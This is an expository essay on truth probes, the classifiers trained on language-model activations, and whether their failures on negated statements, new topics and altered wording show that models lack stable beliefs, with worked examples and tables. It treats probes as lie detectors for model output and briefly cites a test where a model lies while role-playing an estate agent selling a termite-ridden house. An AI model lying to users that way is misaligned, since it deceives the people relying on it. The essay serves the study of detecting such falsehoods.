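# Do truth probes that fail in new contexts show that language models lack stable beliefs?

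## What a truth probe measures and why its transfer is taken to bear on belief

A truth probe is a small classifier that sorts statements into true and false using only the numbers a language model computes while processing them. Researchers have built such probes since about 2022, partly to flag false output before a user relies on it, and partly to try to learn what a model takes to be true when nobody can trust what it writes. The probes often do well on the kind of statement used to train them but badly on some others, such as sentences containing "not", statements about a new subject, or statements made in a conversation or role-play. Whether these failures are evidence against stable beliefs in language models depends a good deal on what a probe measures.

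### From text to activations

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's list by adding numbers computed from that list and the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used activations from layer 12 of Meta's LLaMA3-8B, each a list of 4,096 numbers.

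A probe builder has to choose a token and a layer. The choice of token depends on the fact that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) illustrate this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* with the sentence "The earth is round". The activation for "The" carries nothing about the rest of the sentence, while the one for "round" can draw on all of it. So if the model computes a judgement about the statement, the probe should look for it at the end.

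Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, in a prompt that called for the label TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced the model's activations, one position and layer at a time, with activations recorded from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing activations at the city's name shifted the answer towards TRUE, as expected. Replacing them at the statement's last word and full stop also did so, although neither contains the city's name, and they took their activations from there.

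Researchers choose which layer to probe mostly by trial and error. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tried five of the 32 layers in each of two models and found that layer 20 worked best in one and layer 16 in the other on their topic datasets. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses their design, sweeps the layers and keeps the one that scores best on held-out data.

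### Building the probe

The builder collects statements whose truth value is known, feeds them to the model one at a time, and records one activation, h, for each. A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, as long as h, and a single number b. Its score for a statement is

s = w·h + b

that is, multiply each number in h by its matching weight, add up the products, then add b. A score above zero counts as "true". The weights define the truth direction: moving an activation along w raises the score, and moving it at right angles to w changes nothing. The number b raises or lowers all scores together, so it sets the threshold.

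The simplest way to get w is to subtract the mean activation of the false statements from the mean activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark call a probe built this way a mass-mean probe. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true statements give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2); two false ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). Then w = (3, 1). Setting b = −12 puts the threshold halfway between the means. The true statements then score 1 and 9, and the false ones score −7 and −3, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

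Logistic regression converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then adjusts w and b to make the training labels (1 for true, 0 for false) as probable as possible. It uses any feature that helps separate the training examples, which can include features the builder didn't intend. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where the direction for truth is not at right angles to the direction for an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from that feature. This helps on more data of the same kind, but w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means still does, provided the unrelated feature varies equally among true and false statements.

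The tilt can greatly change how much a probe's direction affects the model's answers, even when it barely changes the probe's accuracy. Marks and Tegmark trained difference-of-means and logistic regression probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words. They measured how far this moved the model towards answering TRUE, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model answers TRUE as confidently as it does for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 against 0.55).

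*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced a third method, contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. The method writes out each yes–no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It subtracts the mean activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" versions, to remove the difference due only to the two words. It then searches for a w and b that give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to one, with one of them close to zero. To do this, it penalises [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² and the square of the smaller probability. Without the second penalty, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and still satisfy the first. Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression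 with labels.

Properties other than truth also flip between the paired versions, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy. Accuracy calculated this way can't fall below 50%, and a probe that got every answer in a new dataset backwards would score 100%.

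### Accuracy, ranking and the threshold

Accuracy is the share of statements on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives the true statements "Oslo is in Norway" and "Lima is in Peru" scores of 3 and 1, and the false statements "Cairo is in Japan" and "Quito is in Spain" scores of 2 and −2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (the exception is Lima's 1 against Cairo's 2), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, which requires as much information about truth as an AUROC of 1, since reversing the sign of the scores turns one into the other.

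The two measures can come apart completely. Here is one probe, with its threshold at zero, on four invented sets of scores:

| | Two true statements | Two false statements | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training context | 3, 2 | −1, −2 | 100% | 1 |
| Everything shifted up by 6 | 9, 8 | 5, 4 | 50% | 1 |
| Ranking lost | 3, −2 | 2, −1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Ranking inverted | −1, −2 | 3, 2 | 0% | 0 |

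In the shifted row, the probe labels all four statements true, so its accuracy is 50%. It still scores every true statement above every false one, and raising the threshold from 0 to 6.5 makes all four labels correct. Accuracy is also 50% in the row below, but no threshold there separates the true statements from the false ones. A reader who sees only the accuracy can't tell the two cases apart. AUROC measures the ranking, but it has to be computed within each context. Pooling the training and shifted scores lowers it to 0.75, because some false statements in the shifted context score higher than true ones in the training context.

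Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on short factual sentences and tested them on 245 sentences written by the model OPT-6.7b. The probe on layer 28 reached 63.6% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.76. The probes called about 70% of the sentences true, while human judges had marked just under half of them true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71.3%. The misplaced threshold therefore explains only part of the failure. An AUROC of 0.76 means that when a true sentence is paired with a false one, the probe scores the false one higher about a quarter of the time, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

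*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives a cleaner demonstration, using probes for whether a video-language model has received enough evidence to answer a question. The old threshold's accuracy was on average 23 percentage points below that of the best possible threshold. Refitting only the threshold on eight labelled videos, with the direction frozen, closed 92.7% of that gap. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most videos in those test settings were in the "not ready" class, and even the best threshold beat always answering "not ready" by less than three percentage points. The probes' ranking of videos carried over, but it was mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.76.

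For the same reason, a probe's output is not a degree of confidence, even when it lies between 0 and 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no calibration figures for its probes because it treats their outputs only as scores. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves every result in the paper unchanged.

Marks and Tegmark avoid the threshold by subtracting the mean activation from their data and using probes with no b. This makes sense for studying directions, but their transfer results depend on having a batch of statements to average over, which isn't available when a probe has to judge a single sentence in the middle of a conversation.

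### Where the general truth direction came from

The idea that one probe might work everywhere came from transfer results. Burns and colleagues trained their method on one dataset and tested it on others with different tasks. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The researchers suggested that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of what is true.

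Azaria and Mitchell wrote that testing a probe on an unseen topic matters because it requires the probe "to extract the LLM's internal belief" instead of learning how information on one topic lines up with the labels. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on five, and tested it on the sixth. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it had no single truth direction. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 54% on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

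Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that probes of this design failed on negated sentences, and they drew the opposite conclusion. Marks and Tegmark responded by using simpler, less ambiguous statements and strictly linear probes. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on statements comparing two numbers by size scored above 95% on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two subjects have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false. This result and the interventions described above persuaded Marks and Tegmark that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements linearly.

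There is now at least one account of how such a direction could form. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Tracking whether a text is mostly true or mostly false helps the model predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones linearly. This makes a truth direction plausible, but not one that holds in every context. Bürger and colleagues (2024) called the existence of a single general truth direction "controversial".

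### From failed transfer to missing belief

Both the hopeful and the sceptical readings rely on an idea about how people's beliefs work. Someone who believes that the pharmacy shuts at six will use that belief whenever closing time matters, whether they are planning an errand, answering a neighbour or reading a website that gives the wrong hours. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, applies this idea to a model's answers by looking for beliefs that stay consistent across related questions. The same idea can be applied to activations. If a model believes a claim, the state that makes up the belief should be present whenever the claim is at issue, and a truth probe that reads that state should work there too. On this argument, a probe that fails in a new context was not reading a belief, and perhaps there was none to read.

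Levinstein and Herrmann made only part of this argument. They concluded from the failures that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training set but not elsewhere. This conclusion concerns the probes, and they left whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Inferring a missing belief from a failed probe also requires assuming that a competent probe would have found the belief if it existed, and that a belief must look the same in every context.

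Denying either of these gives a different explanation of the failure, so there are three possible explanations. First, the belief may be absent, in which case nothing in the model tracks whether the claims are true, and the probe picked up something correlated with truth, such as how closely "Beijing" and "China" are associated. Second, the probe may be poor. The model has a suitable state, but the probe misses it because of a shifted threshold, a tilted direction or a badly chosen layer. A poor probe can pick up the same correlate, but here the model also has a state that a better probe could find. Third, the state may be context-bound, guiding the model in some contexts and not in others. Burns and colleagues came close to this third explanation when they listed the limits of their method. It works only if the model can judge the input and also "actively evaluates the truth" of it, and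 they did not know when that condition holds.

### Stable code and stable verdict

"The same in every context" can mean that a model makes the same judgment in each context or that it encodes the judgment in the same way, and transfer experiments tend to conflate the two. Suppose a furniture firm keeps one order book in its shop and another in its warehouse. A tick in the shop's book means that the customer has paid, while a tick in the warehouse's book means that the customer still owes money. Order 212 is paid, so it has a tick in the shop's book and none in the warehouse's. Both books record the same fact about the order, but they mark it differently. A new employee who learned to read the shop's book and applied the same rule in the warehouse would get every order backwards, with an AUROC of 0.

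Now suppose both books use a tick for "paid", but the warehouse was never told that order 212 had been paid for. The employee's rule works for both books, and by using it the employee finds that the two records conflict on whether order 212 was paid.

A model has a stable code if the same direction in activation space marks truth in every context, and a stable verdict if its internal state treats the same claim as true in every context. As the order books show, either can hold without the other. If the verdict is stable but the code changes, a probe fails in a new context even though the model's verdict on every claim is the same as before. When only the code is stable, the probe reads the model's state correctly but is still marked wrong where the verdict has changed, because researchers score it against the facts. For example, if a model is playing a flat-earther and its internal state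 changes to treat "The Earth is round" as false, a probe that detects this change is scored as wrong.

The first kind of failure is not evidence against a stable belief, because it concerns only how the model encodes its verdicts. The second bears directly on belief. A low AUROC alone doesn't show which kind occurred, and a high AUROC on a new topic doesn't show that the model's verdicts are stable. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so no claim appeared in both sets. Success on that test is evidence that the model encodes truth similarly across topics, but finding out whether it keeps its verdict on a claim requires putting that claim in more than one context.

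## Why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value and changes very little else, so researchers can conveniently test whether a probe transfers by reusing the same facts and flipping the labels. A probe that detects truth should score "Paris is in France" high and "Paris is not in France" low, while one that only detects how strongly Paris and France are associated would score both high.

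### The failures of 2023

Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test in 2023 on LLaMA 30b, one of Meta's first-generation models. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, at three late layers out of 60. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The accuracies were:

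| Tested on | Trained on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Affirmative statements, other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Science, negated | Affirmative statements, other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, negated | All affirmative statements plus negated company statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Affirmative statements, other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
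| Companies, negated | Affirmative statements, other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Companies, negated | All affirmative statements plus negated science statements | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

An accuracy of 37.3% means the probe partly inverted the ranking of true and false statements, because a misplaced threshold alone couldn't push accuracy that low. If true statements still scored above false ones, the worst threshold would give every statement the same label, which is right about half the time. At 37.3%, the probe labeled false statements as true about 25 percentage points more often than it did true ones.

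Levinstein and Herrmann suggested that the probes might have learned a feature such as "true and contains no negation" instead of truth. But a probe that tracked this feature would classify all negated statements as false and score about 50% on them. Accuracy well below 50% requires a feature that is negatively correlated with truth in negated statements.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, using each sentence and its negation as a pair. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score the scoring rule allows. The probes had mostly learned to detect the negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. These outputs keep both of the method's penalties close to zero, because they add up to about one and one of them is near zero, but they don't indicate which sentence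 is true.

Subtracting each group's mean activation largely prevents this for a linear probe, because both groups then have the same average score before the conversion to probabilities. The figures above come from a network with a hidden layer, which can still use other differences between the groups, so they are weak evidence against the linear version of the method. Bürger and colleagues later tested contrast-consistent search on similar pairs from another model. It averaged 84.8% on topics it hadn't seen, although the results varied a lot between training runs.

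### Two directions in place of one

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negated statements in 2024. They took statements on six topics, negated each one, and recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Then they approximated every activation h with the equation

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, with each topic's affirmative and negated versions counted as separate datasets. The truth label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, is a direction in activation space that leads from false statements to true ones, whatever their polarity. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, leads from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Least squares fits both directions by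 minimizing the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximations.

Putting in the two values of p gives

affirmative: h ≈ μ + τ·(t_G + t_P)
negated: h ≈ μ + τ·(t_G − t_P)

The product τ·p is the truth value of a statement with any "not" taken out. "Paris is not in France" is false (τ = −1) and negated (p = −1), so τ·p = +1, the same as for the true, affirmative statement "Paris is in France." So t_G marks whether the sentence as written is true, and t_P marks whether it would be true without the "not".

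On topics left out of the fitting, the AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

What t_P represents in the model is less certain. It could be a judgement about the embedded claim or, as Marks and Tegmark had already suggested, a simpler feature for "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so this feature would correlate positively with truth on affirmative statements and negatively on negated ones. The probability a model assigns to a text shows the same reversal. LLaMA-2-70B's log probabilities had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France a higher probability than any other country.

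Number comparisons give some support to the association reading. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along t_G but not along t_P. This is what we would expect if t_P tracks association, because two numbers are no more closely associated when the comparison between them is true. If t_P instead tracked the truth of the embedded claim, it should have separated these statements, since the embedded claim is the whole sentence when there is no "not". Bürger's own interpretation, that the model treats these sentences as neither affirmative nor negated, also fits the data.

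### When the probe works, guesses or inverts

Suppose a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements only. The true statements have mean μ + t_G + t_P and the false ones have mean μ − t_G − t_P, so the difference is 2(t_G + t_P). The factor of 2 doesn't affect how the probe ranks statements, so we can drop it and write the probe direction as w = t_G + t_P.

Now apply this w to negated statements. The average true one differs from the average false one by 2(t_G − t_P), so their scores differ by

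2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two directions. The cross terms cancel whatever the angle between the directions. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements the right way round. If the lengths are equal, it guesses, and if t_P is longer, it inverts.

The table below shows this for activations with two numbers, with t_G fixed at (3, 0). The scores are for the average statement of each kind, measured from the mean of its dataset. The AUROCs assume that individual activations are normally distributed around those averages, with a standard deviation of 2 in each number.

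| t_P | w | Affirmative: true, false | Negated: true, false | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 10, −10 | 8, −8 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| (0, 2.5) | (3, 2.5) | 15.25, −15.25 | 2.75, −2.75 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 18, −18 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 25, −25 | −7, 7 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

As t_P gets longer, the probe gets better on affirmative statements and worse on negated ones. So an excellent score on affirmative statements, even ones about new topics, doesn't show that the probe will work on negated ones.

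Real models have produced several of these outcomes. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a direction trained on affirmative statements did not separate true from false negated ones, a result close to the guessing row. Levinstein and Herrmann's 37.3% accuracy looks like partial inversion. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports almost complete inversion, but only in early layers.

The formula applies to linear probes, and Levinstein and Herrmann used a nonlinear one, but the training data causes the same problem for both. If every training statement is affirmative, p is always +1, so τ (the truth of the sentence) and τ·p (the truth of the claim it affirms or negates) are equal for every example. A probe of any design therefore can't learn from these labels which of the two to track.

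### Training on both polarities

Joint fitting, which trains one probe on labelled examples from several contexts at once, fixes this failure. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, half of the true ones contribute t_G + t_P to the mean and half contribute t_G − t_P. The t_P terms cancel, leaving w = t_G. In the last row of the table, this changes w from (3, 4) to (3, 0). True statements then score 9 and false ones score −9, whether they are affirmative or negated.

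Adding a few negated examples to the training data does not fix the problem. If 90% of the training statements are affirmative, the average value of p is 0.8, and w = t_G + 0.8·t_P. In the same example w is (3, 3.2), and a true negated statement scores 9 − 12.8 = −3.8, so the probe still inverts. Levinstein and Herrmann were surprised that adding 550 negated statements about companies to about 16,000 affirmative statements helped so little on negated statements about science. The additions made up roughly 3% of the training data, which would hardly have changed a difference-of-means probe. A neural network can in principle make better use of a small group of examples, but the result is still poor evidence that the language model contained nothing better for a probe to find.

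Bürger and colleagues trained several classifiers on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from five topics, then tested them on both kinds of statement from a sixth. Their method, TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction), finds t_G and a second direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. It uses the second direction to adjust the classification threshold, because the best threshold differs slightly between the two polarities. Average accuracy was 93.9% for TTPD, 94.6% for logistic regression and 92.2% for difference of means. TTPD therefore had no advantage over logistic regression on new topics once the training data included both polarities.

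Bürger also tested TTPD and logistic regression on lies. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent selling a termite-ridden house, and Bürger sorted 104 of its replies into clear lies and clear truths. TTPD classified 93.8% of them correctly and logistic regression 79%. Most of TTPD's mistakes seem to come from the threshold. For example, it classified about 200 false statements about cities as true and made no other errors on that dataset, even though t_G scored every true statement there above every false one.

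Adding negated statements can also bring a probe's direction closer to one that affects the model's answers. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the probe's training data, the difference-of-means direction became better at making the model treat false Spanish translations as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect), the effect rose from 0.77 to 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter model. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements cut the effect in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.71 to 0.26, a drop Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for.

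The two-direction method carries over to newer models. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models, fitted Bürger's equation to Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and Spanish words and their negations. The direction t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 1.0 when affirmative and negated statements were tested separately. The study then froze the direction and applied it to 200 held-out statements in 15 models, where the AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.

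### Is the model or the probe at fault?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the failure to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negations of the same statements. They did this for six topics, eight Llama models and four kinds of probe: logistic regression, difference of means, a small neural network, and a linear support vector machine, which separates the activations for true and false statements by the widest margin. They counted a probe as generalising if its AUROC on the negated statements was above 0.5.

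| Models | Topics on which probes generalised, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

More capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes and that the inconsistency lies in the models. To check that the truth direction came from the model and not the probes, they also compared the trained Llama-3.1-8B with a copy that had random weights. On statements about animals, all four probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 with the random one.

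Bürger's equation predicts most of this. How well a linear probe trained only on affirmative statements works on negated ones depends on the relative lengths of t_G and t_P, which are properties of the model at the chosen layer. Bao's results would follow if t_P were shorter relative to t_G in more capable models. All four probes were trained on the same ambiguous labels, so it isn't surprising that they failed together.

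But the choice of training data is also part of building a probe, and Bao and colleagues held it fixed. In LLaMA2-13B-chat, probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on two of six topics, yet Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in the same model by training on both affirmative and negated statements. The model encoded truth differently in the two kinds of statement, which is the inconsistency that Bao and colleagues detected, but this doesn't imply that its verdicts differed.

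The smallest models are the best candidates for having no general truth direction, since probes failed on every topic, but two details of the design make this result hard to interpret. First, Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this separation had a clear peak only for Spanish vocabulary, so the chosen layer may have been a bad one for the other five topics. Second, the criterion for success was an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe at 0.51 passes, while probes at 0.5 and 0.1 fail alike. Yet a probe at 0.5 does no better than chance, whereas one at 0.1 separates true from false statements well but ranks them in reverse.

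### What a negation failure shows about belief

We have good reason to expect beliefs to respect negation. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that formal theories define belief over a set of claims that includes the negation of each claim in it. Someone who believes that the pharmacy shuts at six should reject the claim that it doesn't. If they accepted both, and did the same for most other claims, it would be hard to say that they believed either. So if a model's internal state represents "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as equally true, that state is a poor candidate for a belief.

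This requirement applies to the model's state, though, and the score from a probe trained on affirmative statements adds contributions from both t_G and t_P. In the last row of the worked example, the false statement "Paris is not in France" gets a score of 7, which counts as true. t_G contributes −9, which correctly marks the sentence as false, and t_P contributes 16, which reflects the fact that Paris is in France. The probe scores both a claim and its negation as true only because it adds these two numbers. Where a direction like t_G exists, the inversion therefore gives no reason to think that the model accepts both.

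A linear probe trained on labelled negations can't be doing all the logic of negation itself. Suppose the activations contained only the truth of the embedded claim along one direction and the presence of "not" along another. The probe would need a positive weight on the embedded claim to rank affirmative statements correctly and a negative weight on it to rank negated ones correctly, and no single w can have both. Since t_G ranks both polarities correctly, the model must already have combined the claim with the "not" before the layer that the probe reads.

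The sceptic's better objection is that the model's later computation may not rely on what the probe reads. A network can compute a combination of two features without using it. Bürger and colleagues left interventions on t_G for future work. Marks and Tegmark did intervene, but on affirmative statements about Spanish words, so their results don't show that the model uses the direction when it processes a negated statement.

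Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models (trained only to predict text) and their post-trained versions (the same models after training as assistants) whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false. Linear probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several of the base models apparently did not use this information when they answered. Post-training corrected their answers.

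In those base models, the probe's success is misleading. If believing a claim requires only a state that distinguishes it from its negation, the base models already had beliefs about negated statements before post-training. If that state must also guide what the model says when asked, they lacked those beliefs, even though the probe could classify the statements as true or false almost perfectly.

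## Transfer to new topics, new wording and other kinds of truth

Studies conflict on whether truth probes still work when a statement's subject, wording or task changes. The early probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Marks and Tegmark carried over fairly well to new topics. Later studies found probes whose performance fell nearly to chance on new datasets, truth directions almost at right angles to each other, and a gap between true and false statements that shrank as the wording became less familiar.

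### One training dataset or 41

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a logistic regression probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each example paired a question with a right or wrong answer. The probe classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When asked directly whether the answers were correct, the model scored 63.3% on those eight datasets, so it had some information about them that the probe missed.

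They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested them on the same eight datasets, which come from three other tasks: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing a story or sentence. Accuracy on these unseen tasks rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for difference of means. Ten examples from each training dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the training data mattered much more than the number of examples. Adding training examples from the eight test datasets raised logistic regression to 79.1% but difference of means only to 71.6%, which suggests that the difference-of-means probe could learn nearly everything it used from other tasks.

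GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for many of the datasets that came with only correct answers, so a probe could do well on unseen tasks partly by detecting machine-written text. This shortcut can't explain the whole result, because the sentence-completion datasets come with their own wrong endings, and the difference-of-means probe still averaged about 68% on them. The probes also use selected internal outputs from several layers at once, so even success without the shortcut wouldn't establish a single truth direction within one layer.

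### Directions at right angles

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much less hopeful conclusion. The researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, biology, arithmetic and the content of short passages. Another language model marked each answer against the correct one, and the researchers trained logistic regression probes to predict the mark from Qwen's activation at the end of the answer. Probes trained on the general-knowledge datasets worked on each other's data, but those trained on biology and arithmetic mostly didn't transfer.

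To compare two probes, Azizian and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between their weights:

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (|w_A||w_B|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs of datasets had cosines below 0.5, but the cosine between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets, was above 0.7. Probes also transferred better between datasets with higher cosines, with a correlation of 0.59.

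"Orthogonal" overstates this somewhat. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. This model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a lot of overlap by comparison.

Testing probes on new tasks gives stronger evidence than measuring the angles between them. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task was left out. With ordinary thresholds, these probes labelled 52% of the correct answers on an unseen task as correct, along with 34% of the wrong ones. A larger probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better. Training on all seven tasks worked, though slightly less well than training on the target task alone and about as well as adding up the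 weights of the seven separate probes.

But unlike the probes in most of the studies above, these had to predict whether an answer the model had just given was wrong. If the model miscalculates a sum and gives the result as its best answer, it may well represent that answer as true. A probe can then succeed only by picking up signs that a mistake is likely, such as uncertainty, and those signs could easily differ between recalling a date and doing arithmetic. So the failures are weaker evidence about how the model encodes the truth of a claim than they first appear.

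A low cosine doesn't guarantee poor transfer either. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions from 10 to 30 multiple-choice questions per subject. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the school science and biology directions had an absolute cosine below 0.16. Yet on biology questions, choosing the answer that scored highest along the science direction was 20.4 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The biology direction gave no improvement, probably because it came from so few questions. The low cosine may therefore reflect a noisy estimate more than a difference in how the model represents correctness in the two subjects.

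Armstrong and colleagues also found that the science direction transferred poorly to TruthfulQA. It improved the same model's accuracy by 4.8 points, while a direction fitted on 50 TruthfulQA questions improved it by 41.5 points.

### Typos, unusual word order and translation

All of these experiments test an already trained probe on new data. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained and tested a new probe on each kind of text. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, machine translation into French and Spanish, or negation. A change in the direction that encodes truth can't explain a failure here, because the new probe can learn the new direction.

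They measured how unfamiliar each kind of text was by the model's perplexity on it, which is

exp(−average of log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC of probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The same happened with three other datasets. The slope of the decline varied widely between models. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, it was −0.07 (nearly flat) for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested.

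Negation did not change the AUROC of the retrained probes. This supports the view that the negation failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the probes' training data and not from missing information in the model. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without making the text measurably less familiar to the model, which is the opposite of what the perplexity account predicts.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models have "shallow, non-robust knowledge representations", and one of their results gives this some support. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether each altered statement was correct, its answers got worse more steeply than the probes did (a slope of −0.64, against about −0.45), so the problem doesn't seem to lie only in the probes.

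But altering the text can also remove the information needed to judge it. Two extra letters turn "Austria" into "Australia", and a few random typos can make a name unrecognisable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little without a floor (what simple features of the input already predict) and a ceiling (what anyone could predict from the whole input). He demonstrates this with small models trained to combine the results of several studies, a task where he can calculate both limits. Under a shift in the data, a probe's R², the share of variation it accounts for, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the available range that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, but the model represented the remaining information about as well as before.

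Nobody knows the highest accuracy a probe could reach on statements full of typos. Haller and colleagues also chose each probe's layer using the original text and kept that layer for the altered versions. If the model needs more layers to process strange text, that layer may be too early.

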